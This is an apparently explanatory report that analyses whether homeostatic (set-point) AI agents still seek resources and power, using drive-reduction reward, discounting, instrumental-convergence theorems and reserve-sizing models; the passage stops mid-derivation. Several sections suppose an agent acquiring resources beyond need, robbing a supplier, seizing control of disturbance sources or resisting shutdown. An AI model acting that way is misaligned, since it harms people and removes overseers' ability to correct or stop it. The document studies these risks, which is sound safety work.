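# Resource acquisition by homeostatic agents: when satiation limits power-seeking

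## What a homeostatic agent minimises

Homeostasis is how a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water balance nearly steady while its surroundings change. A homeostatic agent is a decision-maker, living or artificial, that minimises the expected distance of certain variables from their target values, now and in the future. Standard models in economics and artificial intelligence (AI) mostly assume instead that an agent maximises some quantity, such as profit or points in a game.

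The difference matters for AI safety because one worry in the field is power-seeking. An agent seeks power when it acquires general means of influence, such as resources, control or continued operation, because they serve its other goals. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example, can always use another factory, but one built to keep a room at 20 °C seems to reach a point where it has enough. In his 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong granted that an agent content with some level of success looks attractive in theory, but argued that it may not stay content. How far contentment restrains a homeostatic agent depends on what the agent adds up and over how long.

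A homeostatic agent minimises deviation, the distance between a regulated variable and its target value, called the set-point. Suppose someone heating a house with a wood stove in winter likes the living room at 20 °C. At 17 °C the deviation is three degrees. At 22 °C it is two, and the occupant opens a window. Psychologists call the push to act that a deviation produces a drive, and Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this concept in 1943. At 20 °C the drive is zero, and adding another log to the fire would create a new deviation by overheating the room.

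### From drive to reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this picture into mathematics. Their agent has N regulated variables. Write $h_{i,t}$ for the value of variable i at time t and $h_i^*$ for its set-point. The drive is then

$$d_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

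The drive is the m-th root of the sum of the variables' deviations, each raised to the power n. When n = m = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. (The 2014 paper mistakenly gives n = m = 1 for that case.) With a single variable, the drive is the deviation raised to the power n/m, so it equals the deviation when n = m, and large deviations count disproportionately when n is larger than m. If n is twice m, a room three degrees off counts nine times as much as a room one degree off.

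The exact formula does not matter. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) requires only a function that has its minimum at the set-point and rises steadily away from it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a proposal for artificial agents, uses preferred ranges instead of points. The machine's task objective then includes a penalty for leaving those ranges, and the designer chooses the penalty's weight.

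In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward in the long run. Usually the designer decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin instead define the reward for a step as the fall in drive over that step, $d_t - d_{t+1}$, so a rise in drive is a punishment.

So the same good can have a large, small or negative value to a homeostatic agent, depending on the agent's current state. In one simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), an agent's energy has a set-point of 0, falls by 0.003 every step and rises by 0.1 with a meal. The drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive. A meal gives a reward of about 8.8 when energy is at −0.5, about 1 at −0.1, and about −0.9 at the set-point.

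### Why collecting this reward means minimising deviation

An agent rewarded for reducing deviation has no incentive to let the room go cold just to warm it up again. It loses as much reward when drive rises as it gains when drive later falls, and the gain is discounted because it comes later.

The general result requires a discount factor, γ, the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to this one. With γ = 0.9 a day, a reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after counts for 0.81 times as much. (This corresponds to a continuous discount rate r of about 0.105 a day, since γ = exp(−r).) If the agent lets the room's temperature slip by one degree and restores it a day later, its total discounted reward is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1.

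Now add up the discounted rewards of a whole plan. Every deviation after the first appears in the sum twice, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the step after it. The deviation $d_{t+1}$ therefore enters with weight $-\gamma^t$ and again with weight $+\gamma^{t+1}$, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Hence

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t+1}) \;=\; d_0 \;-\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t d_{t+1}$$

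Because the starting deviation $d_0$ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, any plan that maximises the left side also minimises the sum of discounted future deviations.

For example, suppose the room starts four degrees too cold and γ is 0.9 per hour. One plan warms the room to the target within the hour, keeps it there, and earns a reward of 4. A second plan lets the room slip to six degrees off after the first hour, then three after the second and none after the third, and earns −2 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 3.13. The difference, 0.87, is a tenth of the second plan's discounted deviation, which is 8.7.

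The identity also implies that an agent starting in perfect balance ($d_0 = 0$) can never raise its total above zero, so it can only limit its losses.

Keramati and Gutkin prove the equivalence for paths that end at the set-point. If a path ends elsewhere after $T$ steps, the right-hand side has a further term, $-\gamma^T d_T$. This term goes to zero over an infinite future if deviations are bounded. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) prove the continuous-time version in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, where discounted reward equals the present drive minus $r$ times the discounted total of future drive.

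The theory of reward shaping gives the same result. Designers often add a bonus for states that look promising, but a careless bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it and back off repeatedly. A bonus of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state), where Φ is any score of states, doesn't change which plan is best, because it adds only a constant over a whole run. If Φ is minus the drive, drive reduction splits into a harmless bonus of this form, $d_t - \gamma d_{t+1}$, and a penalty, $-(1-\gamma)d_{t+1}$. Only the penalty affects which plan is best.

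At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes. Over a finite run of T steps, the intermediate deviations in the total reward $(d_0 - d_1) + (d_1 - d_2) + \dots$ cancel, leaving $d_0 - d_T$, the first deviation minus the last. Both heating plans above therefore earn 4, as would a plan that let the pipes freeze at midnight but returned the room to 20 °C by morning.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent must discount the future to stay stable, which is right for an agent that collects drive reductions. They illustrate this with an hour's hill walk between a drop-off point and a pick-up point, where height stands for drive. Without discounting, descents minus climbs add up to the same total on every route, because the start and end points are fixed. The illustration is a little loose, though, because a walker who minimises the sum of the heights themselves, with each minute weighted equally, still does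 best by going down to the valley and staying there as long as possible. An agent that minimises deviation directly therefore needs no discounting over a finite horizon.

The distinction can matter in training even when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of ten steps, drive-reduction reward gives the final deviation more than ninety times the weight of any earlier one, so the agent has a strong incentive to finish in balance but little incentive to be in balance before then.

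### Drift, disturbance and the horizon

In the 2014 model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon and colleagues point out that the agent therefore has to reach its set-point only once and, once sated, can stay idle forever.

Bodies and houses do not stay at their set points on their own. Laurencon and colleagues gave their agent an internal state that drifts by itself. Their general equation also has a random term for what the agent cannot control, such as the weather or other agents, though they left it out of their simulations. Drift alone is enough to require an agent to keep acting. With the settings of Yoshida and Man, one meal makes up for about 33 steps of ordinary energy use, so the agent has to find food about once every 33 steps to maintain its energy level.

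A disturbance is less regular: an event outside the agent's choice that pushes a regulated variable away from its set-point, or interrupts its supply. A hard frost is a disturbance, and so is a wood delivery that does not come. The horizon, T, is how far ahead the agent counts deviations at all. Discounting makes distant frosts matter gradually less, whereas a horizon of one week removes next month's frost from the calculation altogether. (What the sum should contain after someone switches the agent off is a further choice, which the drive function does not settle.)

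Once the state can move by itself, minimising deviation now can conflict with minimising it over time. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever. An infection triggers a defence that pushes body temperature away from its normal value, and the body tolerates the extra error for some days because the total error is smaller. An agent that minimises the discounted sum will take such detours whenever they reduce that sum.

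### Four systems that look alike

Discussions of "satisfiable" goals often conflate several designs that behave quite differently. Suppose the room is at 20 °C, frost is forecast, and the wood merchant may be snowed in next week.

| System | Rule | What it does about wood |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heat when the room is below the set-point | Nothing, since the room is warm |
| Homeostatic planner | Choose the plan with the lowest expected deviation, now and later | Orders wood if that lowers expected deviation by more than the order costs |
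| Satisficer | Accept any plan whose expected result clears a threshold | Orders none, some or a forest, provided the plan clears the threshold |
| Maximiser of a bounded utility | Choose the plan with the highest expected utility, where utility has a ceiling | Orders more as long as another load raises expected utility |

The distinction between a thermostat and a planner dates from the beginnings of cybernetics. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described behaviour guided by the margin of error between an object's present state and its goal, and divided it into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba following a source is non-predictive because it tracks the source's current position, while a cat chasing a mouse is predictive because it runs towards where the mouse will be. A thermostat is also non-predictive. It responds only to the present error,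 so it does nothing when the error is zero and never stores fuel. Hull's drive theory had a similar limitation. As Laurencon and colleagues note, it cannot explain why an animal at its set-point eats ahead of a future need.

Only a system that forecasts has reason to prepare, but the forecast need not be an explicit calculation. According to Yoshida and colleagues, most work on homeostatic reinforcement learning uses agents that have no model of their body or surroundings and learn the relevant regularities from experience. Simulated agents of this kind have learned to act on a warning while still in balance. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) mentions homeostatic learning as a case where behaviour can anticipate future imbalance, but finds no single agent in the work it reviews that handles long horizons, risk and competing objectives together throughout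 a continuing lifetime.

Satisficers cause more confusion, partly because writers use the word for two things. Armstrong's satisficer has a target of nine paperclips, but the target applies to the expected number, so it is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having built ten. A reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out that this satisficer should also be satisfied with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips, since the expected yield is ten. An agent that maximises a utility capped at nine paperclips would value that gamble at almost nothing and make nine paperclips. Armstrong also mentions that such an agent may keep counting its paperclips, because it can never be quite certain that it has nine.

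A homeostatic planner formally maximises a bounded utility, the negative of the regulated variable's deviation from its target, which is at most zero. It differs from a paperclip maximiser in two ways. First, its utility falls on both sides of the target, so too much of the regulated variable is as much a failure as too little. Second, deviation is counted anew in each period, so success today does not remove the need to regulate the variable tomorrow. Unlike a satisficer, which stops at a good enough result, the planner will pursue any reduction in expected deviation, however slight, unless its objective penalises effort.

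### Satiation of what?

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For the occupant of the house, staying warm is a final goal and getting wood is an instrumental one.

Homeostatic learners acquire instrumental goals as a normal part of learning. Hull's theory had trouble explaining why money motivates people, since money reduces no drive by itself. Keramati and Gutkin's theory avoids this problem because learning passes the value of a drive reduction back to whatever predicts it or leads to it. Money is then valuable because it will prevent deviations from set-points. Yoshida and colleagues also report a rival suggestion, that people set themselves financial targets which are themselves set-points. A person with such a target has enough at a certain sum, but if money is valued as a means, how much is enough depends on what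 may still go wrong.

Satiation, strictly speaking, is the state in which more of a good no longer lowers present deviation. For the regulated variable this is a solid result: Keramati and Gutkin's simulated thirsty agents stop asking for water when they reach the set-point, because any further drink would carry them past it and count as a punishment. But in that model everything the agent obtains goes straight into its body. If the agent can also keep a reserve outside the regulated variable, the penalty for overshooting doesn't apply to what it stores. An extra tin of food in the cupboard doesn't raise the deviation the way another meal on a full stomach would, and it may prevent a deviation next week. How many tins are worth having depends on how often the shops run out and what it takes to store one, and the drive function includes neither.

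## Why an agent in balance still gains from resources

Much of the case for giving AI systems homeostatic goals depends on supporters' expectation that an agent will stop working once it has met all its set-points. A machine whose owner wants 100 paperclips makes about 100, attends to its other variables and then stops. The same supporters concede that some instrumental objectives, such as money and guarantees against future risks, may have no upper limit. This concession is bigger than it looks, because even an agent in perfect balance could still use a guarantee against future risk.

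The argument against idleness runs as follows:

1. The agent counts future deviation as well as present deviation.
2. Disturbances will come.
3. Some resources would reduce the deviation that the agent expects from those disturbances.
4. At least one of these resources costs the agent less than it saves.
5. So the agent acquires that resource, even if every variable is at its set-point now.

For an agent that minimises expected deviation, step 5 follows from the other four. Any doubt has to be about the premises.

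### Zero deviation now, 99 units expected

Premise 1 is false of a thermostat and of a planner whose discount factor is zero, and the idleness claim is true of both. It is also true of an agent whose task ends. If the machine's objective stops when the customer collects the 100 paperclips, the machine has no reason to build a wall around the bin. But typical homeostatic goals, such as keeping a room at 20 °C or a battery charged, have no set end.

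Premise 2 hardly needs defending outside a simulation. Rooms lose heat, suppliers go bankrupt and sensors fail. (An agent that can never be certain its variables are on target has one more reason to expect deviation.)

A small model shows what follows from these two premises alone. Suppose that in each period the agent completely cancels any deviation it finds, at no cost. A new random disturbance, with mean zero and variance s, then creates the deviation it finds at the start of the next period. The objective counts squared deviations, a form that supporters of homeostatic AI have themselves suggested.

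Now start the agent in perfect balance. Its expected squared deviation is s in the next period, s in the one after, and so on for ever, because each correction comes just before a new disturbance. With discount factor γ, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t s \;=\; \frac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma}$$

For s = 1, this is 0 when γ = 0, 9 when γ = 0.9, 99 when γ = 0.99 and 999 when γ = 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 can therefore have no deviation now and still expect 99 units of it later.

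An agent's residual deviation, V, is the deviation it still expects under its best modest plan. Here that plan is to keep correcting deviations and acquire nothing, so V = γs/(1 − γ). V doesn't depend on the starting deviation, so a badly chilled agent and a perfectly comfortable one have the same V and the same incentive to lower it.

### Which resources help, and at what price

In this model, the agent benefits from resources that lower s, such as insulation or a weather forecast. If a forecast reveals half of the variance in advance, the agent can offset that half before it arrives, and V falls from 99 to 49.5. A second stove is worthless because the agent already cancels all the deviation it finds. A woodpile is useless too, but it becomes useful if deliveries can fail, since the agent then needs fuel to make its corrections. Some acquisitions raise V. A larger house has more windows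 to leak, and a hoard attracts thieves. Premise 3 is therefore plausible if it is limited to "some resources", and which ones depends on the kind of disturbance.

Premise 4 concerns how much an agent would give up for a resource, and here a homeostatic objective does impose a limit, which a paperclip maximiser lacks. Squared deviation can't fall below zero, so no resource can benefit the agent by more than V. With γ = 0.99 and s = 1, the agent would accept a loss of up to 99 in exchange for permanent and total calm, but not a loss of 100.

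Returns also diminish before the agent gets anywhere near that limit. Suppose each layer of insulation halves the variance that remains. The first layer saves 49.5, the second 24.75, the sixth about 1.5 and the seventh about 0.8. At a price of 1 per layer, the agent buys six layers and stops. (The best size of a reserve comes from a similar comparison, with holding costs in place of the price.)

Supporters of homeostatic design also reply that their agents have many set-points, and that effort spent on one variable disturbs the others. They argue that squaring penalizes large disturbances so heavily that the agent should keep its efforts moderate. This is right about large efforts, but near the set-point squaring makes the penalty for a disturbance very small, so it does little to discourage small efforts.

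Under a squared penalty, a small first acquisition is easiest to justify when the agent is in perfect balance. Suppose the occupant of the house also has a set-point for rest, and insulating the attic with effort e pushes rest away from that set-point by e for one period. For a perfectly rested occupant, this adds a penalty of e² and reduces the expected penalty from cold by 0.2e. The rested occupant will make an effort of 0.1, which adds 0.01 and removes 0.02, but not an effort of 1, which adds 1 and removes 0.2. An occupant who is already one unit short of rest won't make even the smaller effort, because it would raise the squared deviation from 1 to 1.21.

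This depends on the shape of the penalty. If the objective counts plain deviations instead of squares, an effort of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty and removes only 0.02, so the rested occupant stays on the sofa. If the objective uses preferred ranges instead of points, any effort that keeps rest within its range adds no penalty.

The scale of the reward also matters. If drive is squared deviation, an agent rewarded for drive reduction, like Keramati and Gutkin's, expects a total reward of −s in the noise model, whatever its discount factor. It loses s when the first disturbance arrives, and after that the rises and falls cancel on average. Halving s is worth 0.5 to this agent, but 49.5 to an agent that minimises the discounted sum directly with γ = 0.99. The two objectives rank plans identically if only deviation counts. But if a designer adds a fixed effort penalty of 1 to both, only the second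 agent insulates the house.

### Spare resources and needed resources

The idea that resources serve nearly any goal is older than the proposals for homeostatic AI. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have an incentive to preserve themselves and amass resources, whatever their purpose. Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means are useful for a wide range of final goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) expressed the claim mathematically, which makes it possible to see how it applies to a satisfied agent.

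In the model, the world consists of regions, each in some state. The agent allocates resources from a pool to these regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total value. Suppose it is indifferent to one region, as the occupant of the house might be to the forest behind it. A "cheap lunch" in the forest is a course of action that ties up some resources without losing any and at some point yields new ones. The intended example is something like solar panels, which return the energy that went into them.

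By Theorem 1, if a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves unused, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the forest. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original optimal plan. Everything outside the forest happens as before, and the agent doesn't care about the forest, so the combined plan is just as good as the original. But the original plan is still optimal too, and it may leave the forest alone.

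Theorem 2 is stronger. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without resources from the forest. If those resources allow a better result than u, every optimal plan takes some of them, because a plan that leaves the forest alone achieves at most u. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the forest. Such an agent still takes the resources if the gain is larger than the most that the state of the forest can matter to it.

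Now suppose the agent is homeostatic and nothing in its world is uncertain. Its value is minus its deviation, so it can't do better than zero. If it can reach zero without the forest, then u = 0, nothing beats u, and Theorem 2 never applies. Only Theorem 1 applies, so the agent is indifferent to whether it fells the forest. If felling takes even slight effort that the agent would rather avoid, it will leave the trees alone, so the supporters of idleness are right when there is no uncertainty.

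Disturbances change this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a deterministic model that values only the final state, so it has no disturbances, but the comparison behind Theorem 2 also applies to expected deviation. The best the agent can expect without the forest is now −V. Any use of the forest that lowers V by more than the utility lost in using it does better, and every optimal plan includes such a use.

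The "Bit Universe" toy example shows the difference in scale. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt, and an agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip another bit. A maximiser wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If it places no value on one region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns that whole region, or all but one bit of it. An agent with a set-point of ten 1s has no use for energy if it starts with ten and nothing ever changes. If chance turns one of its 1s into a 0 every ten steps on average, holding the count at ten for 1,000 steps takes about 100 units, so the agent has to burn about 100 bits somewhere. Its consumption grows with the rate of disturbance and the length of the run, whereas the maximiser's grows with the number of bits that exist.

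The ceiling on savings also makes it easier to protect the forest. If the penalty for disturbing the forest is greater than V, the agent leaves it alone, because no use of the trees can save more than V. No fixed penalty is sure to restrain a maximiser whose possible gains have no ceiling. But this protects the forest only if the agent values it as it is. In the Bit Universe, an agent that gives a region some weight of its own turns bits there into 1s and burns the others, whatever anyone living there might have preferred.

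### Most objectives and this objective

To apply Theorem 2, one has to know what the agent values. A second group of theorems asks what holds for most goals, so that a prediction is possible even when nobody knows the goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move among a finite number of states, collect a reward in each, and follow the best policy for their reward function and discount factor. They define the power of a state z as

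$$\text{POWER}(z,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[\,W_R(z,\gamma) - R(z)\,\big]$$

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $W_R(z,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from z. Subtracting R(z) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has high power if an agent starting there can do well on average across many possible goals.

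"Most" has a special meaning in these theorems. Any reward function can be turned into others by shuffling which state gets which reward. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function we start with, at least as many of all its possible shuffled versions support the claim as contradict it.

The results for most reward functions depend on the discount factor, γ. Suppose one action opens up a relabelled copy of every future that a second action opens up, and perhaps more. Then, under some conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes, the first action is optimal for most reward functions at any discount factor. The additional futures give no advantage at γ = 0, because the agent looks only at the next reward, but they can when γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Few environments have such an exact symmetry. The requirement is looser at γ = 1, where the agent maximises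 its long-run average reward, so only the states it can stay in or cycle through forever matter. For most reward functions, it is then optimal to avoid any particular state that has no exit, and shutdown is usually such a state.

These results don't prove that agents hoard resources, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture for discount factors close to 1. They also show that the action leading to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment with random rewards, the action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while the action that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

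A homeostatic agent isn't exempt from the tendency to seek power just because it isn't greedy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that this tendency holds for any rule that chooses among options based only on their expected utilities, including satisficers that choose at random among all options above their threshold.

In one example, a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways. A ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. A maximiser survives in four of the six. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is certain to survive in the two where death has a utility of 0, and has an even chance in the other four. Averaged over the six assignments, both survive two times out of three, as does an agent that picks an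 ending at random. This average reflects how many of the endings require survival, and depends little on how much utility the agent seeks.

All these theorems therefore cover homeostatic agents, but they don't establish what one known homeostatic agent will do. For example, a squared penalty around 20 °C gives the five room temperatures from 18 to 22 °C rewards of −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4. These rewards can be assigned to the five temperatures in 30 distinct ways, and only in the original does the reward fall with every degree away from a single best temperature. Another assignment describes an agent that likes 18 °C best, hates 19 °C and is fairly happy at 22 °C. What most of these 30 agents do is therefore a poor guide to what the original agent does.

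Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their count gives every shuffled version the same weight, although some are more likely to occur in practice, and designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the point much further. An agent maximises its own values, not a shuffled version of them, so the count doesn't directly show what that agent will do. Thorstad illustrates this with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland replaces the shutdown state and is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If that predicts the agent's behaviour, designers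 can easily retire a dangerous agent. If it doesn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do about shutdown.

The second answer is clearly right for a homeostatic agent, because its objective assigns the same value to all states with the same deviation, however many there are. Its response to shutdown depends on how the sum counts the periods after someone switches it off. If those periods count as zero deviation, the agent in the noise model expects 99 units if it keeps running and none if it is shut down, so shutdown is its best option. If they count as a large deviation, it has a reason to resist shutdown.

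When we know an agent's objective, calculating the value of resources directly is better than counting how many shuffled versions of that objective favor them. Designers who retarget a homeostatic agent normally move its set-point rather than shuffle its rewards at random, and the set-point doesn't appear in V = γs/(1 − γ). As long as the disturbances stay the same, an agent with a set-point of 18 °C gains exactly as much from insulation as one with a set-point of 22 °C.

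### From useful to pursued

A result in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does apply to a single known objective. Tarsney describes a situation by its lotteries, the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent could bring about from there. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. An agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose the situation that gives more power, though some agents will have no use for the additional lotteries.

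Tarsney also has a more demanding version. Suppose every lottery available in the weaker situation lies in the interior of the set available in the stronger one, so that from any of them an agent in the stronger situation could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Then every expected-utility maximiser prefers the stronger situation, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, because it can always move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

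The second result doesn't depend on drawing goals at random, so it holds for a homeostatic agent, with one exception. If the agent can already bring about perfect balance with certainty, no shift of probability improves on that. A lottery that gives one outcome with certainty lies at a corner of the space of lotteries, so it can't be in the interior of any set of lotteries. The result's condition therefore fails in exactly the case where Theorem 2 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares fails, when satisfaction is guaranteed. The exception can disappear once disturbances give every outcome some probability.

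The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that results of this sort are trivial, because power defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful situation will also give something up, or accept a small risk of a bad outcome, to reach it, which isn't trivial. The same definition of power also covers survival, and information, since an agent can always ignore free information. But Tarsney concedes that real choices almost always close off some possibilities while opening others, so the theorems seldom apply exactly. Often nobody can rank an agent's options by power at all without knowing its goals.

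Gallow's objection also has some force against the five-step argument. Premises 3 and 4 together nearly amount to the tautology that a purchase is worthwhile if it is worthwhile. The argument has content only because the noise model quantifies what the agent stands to save, and because insulation, forecasts and spare parts are available for less than that. Predicting what a particular agent will acquire requires knowing the disturbances and prices it faces.

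The most important objection is Thorstad's, which separates three claims: that power improves an agent's chances of reaching its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Writers on instrumental convergence often defend the first claim and then rely on the second or third. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

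A resource's usefulness is a much stronger reason to expect an agent to pursue it when the agent is a homeostatic planner with a single set-point. Such a planner's only goal is to minimise expected deviation, so it will rob the wood merchant if that lowers expected deviation more than anything else it could do. It may well have reasons not to, since a merchant who is still in business next winter can supply more wood. Gallow, in Thorstad's summary, argues more generally that disempowering humans can close off options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. But these reasons are prudential, and they last only as long as the merchant is useful.

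An agent with many set-points is more like Thorstad at the bank, provided that some of those set-points concern other people. If a theft pushes a variable such as "the merchant's property is intact" far from its target, the agent counts that deviation in the same sum as the cold. But having more set-points also makes complete satiation rarer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that one unsatisfied preference among many is enough to keep an agent acquiring. Such an agent would at least rarely be idle. If it has 20 independent variables and each is in balance 95% of the time, all 20 are in balance only about 36% of the time.

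How much the agent acquires depends largely on what kind of preference is still unsatisfied. If it is another set-point, its contribution to V is finite as long as its expected deviation stays bounded and γ is below 1, and the agent stops acquiring resources when the drawbacks of getting the next unit outweigh the benefits. If it is an open-ended preference, such as for as much knowledge as possible, there is no limit on what the agent would give up for more resources, and the other 19 set-points restrain it only to the extent that further acquisition disturbs them.

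Thorstad's third claim, about catastrophic degrees of power, is therefore much harder to establish for a purely homeostatic agent than the second. Tarsney argues that predictions from instrumental convergence become more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since such power improves almost any lottery. A homeostatic agent with that chance would still weigh the loss from taking power against V. In the noise model with s = 1, control over every source of disturbance is worth 9 to an agent with γ = 0.9 and 999 to one with γ = 0.999. If taking control means a loss of 100, only the second agent takes it, although both are in perfect balance when they decide.

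## Buffers and reserves: when they pay and how large they grow

An agent can prepare for a shortage by raising the regulated variable itself above its set point, but this adds deviation immediately. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold. It learns to shiver at the bell, which makes it slightly too warm for a moment and less cold afterwards. Shivering early is worthwhile only if it adds less deviation before the cold than it removes later.

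Suppose the cold will lower the animal's temperature by one degree, and the animal tries to minimize its total squared deviation from its set point. If it warms up by x degrees beforehand, the total is x² + (1 − x)², which is smallest at x = ½. Warming up by half a degree cuts the total from 1 to 0.5. The animal stops there because further warming would add more to the first term than it would remove from the second.

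Satiation does not limit a store outside the regulated variable, such as a larder, because filling it does not push the variable away from its set point. An agent that has eaten enough can therefore keep stocking up, and only the burden of storing the food can stop it.

### The supply example

How large a store is worth keeping depends on a handful of numbers. The supply example, which is this report's own model and not a published one, has as few of them as possible. An agent needs one unit of supply a day. Outages begin at random, at a rate of λ per day, and each lasts D days. A day without supply costs the agent c. The agent can keep a reserve big enough for b days, at a holding cost of k a day for each day's supply, and it refills the reserve for free as soon as an outage ends. Its average cost per day is then

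$$C(b) = k\,b + \lambda c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(D-b,\,0)\big]$$

Now consider adding a little more to the reserve. Each extra day's supply costs k a day for certain. It saves c whenever an outage outlasts the b days already in stock, and such outages begin at a rate of λP(D > b) per day. The agent should keep adding until the two are equal:

$$\lambda c\,P(D>b) = k$$

If λc is at most k, the best reserve is zero. With λ = 0.01 and c = 1, an outage begins every 100 days on average, so even the first day's supply in the larder prevents an average loss of at most 0.01 a day. If keeping that supply loses the agent 0.01 a day or more, the agent does better with an empty larder, even though it knows outages will come and counts every day of them as a loss.

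Suppose outages are exponential with a mean of 2 days, so that an outage is equally likely to end in the next hour however long it has already lasted. Then $P(D>b) = e^{-b/2}$, and the best reserve is

$$b = 2\ln\frac{\lambda c}{k}$$

This gives 4.6 days' supply at k = 0.001 and 18.4 days' at k = 0.000001, so reducing k a thousandfold makes the reserve only four times as large. With no reserve, the agent expects to lose 0.02 a day. With 4.6 days in store, it expects to lose 0.0046 a day to storage and 0.002 to shortages, so its residual deviation V falls to about 0.0066 a day, a third of the level without a reserve.

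The best reserve depends much more on the length of outages than on their frequency, because the mean length multiplies the logarithm while the frequency, λ, is inside it. At k = 0.001, making outages ten times as frequent raises the best reserve from 4.6 days to 9.2. Doubling their mean length has the same effect.

Inventory theory uses a similar rule. In the standard model in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), a firm orders stock each period before it knows the demand, and unmet demand waits. The best policy tops the stock up to a fixed level. Demand should exceed that level with probability

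$$\frac{h + (1-\gamma)g}{s+h}$$

where h is the cost of holding a unit for a period, s the cost of being a unit short, and g the price of a unit. With h = 1, s = 9 and γ very close to 1, the firm should run short in about one period out of ten. (Discounting enters this formula as an addition to the holding cost.)

The same trade-off appears in the timing of production. *Discrete-Time MDP Modeling for Multi-Item Capacitated Lot Sizing with Stochastic Demand Timing* (2026) simulates a producer who expects one order but doesn't know when it will arrive. The paper fixes the cost of late delivery at 1 and varies the cost of holding stock. When holding stock is cheap, the producer makes the goods well ahead. As holding costs rise, production moves later, until further increases barely change the date because there is no longer any reason to produce far in advance.

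### Rare and very long outages

Exponential outages are a mild kind of trouble, because very long ones are extremely rare. Under a power law they are less rare. Suppose that

$$P(D>b) = \Big(\frac{2/3}{b}\Big)^{1.5}$$

for b above 2/3 of a day, which is the shortest possible outage. The mean is 2 days, as before, but now doubling b always divides the chance of a longer outage by about 2.8. The best reserve is $\tfrac{2}{3}(\lambda c/k)^{2/3}$, which is 3.1 days at k = 0.001 and 309 days at k = 0.000001.

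At the higher holding cost (k = 0.001), the agent needs a smaller reserve than it did with exponential outages, because it only aims to cover nine outages out of ten and most power-law outages are short (half end within 1.1 days). At k = 0.000001, it aims to cover all but one in 10,000. With an outage every 100 days, that means one uncovered outage in a million days, or about 2,700 years, so the size of the larger reserve depends on the agent's beliefs about events that nobody has had time to observe.

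An agent can also end up with power-law beliefs about exponential outages. Suppose it knows that outages are exponential but not the rate ν at which they end. Let its beliefs about ν follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown positive rate, with shape a and rate parameter β. Averaging $e^{-\nu b}$ over those beliefs gives

$$P(D>b) = \Big(\frac{\beta}{\beta+b}\Big)^{a}$$

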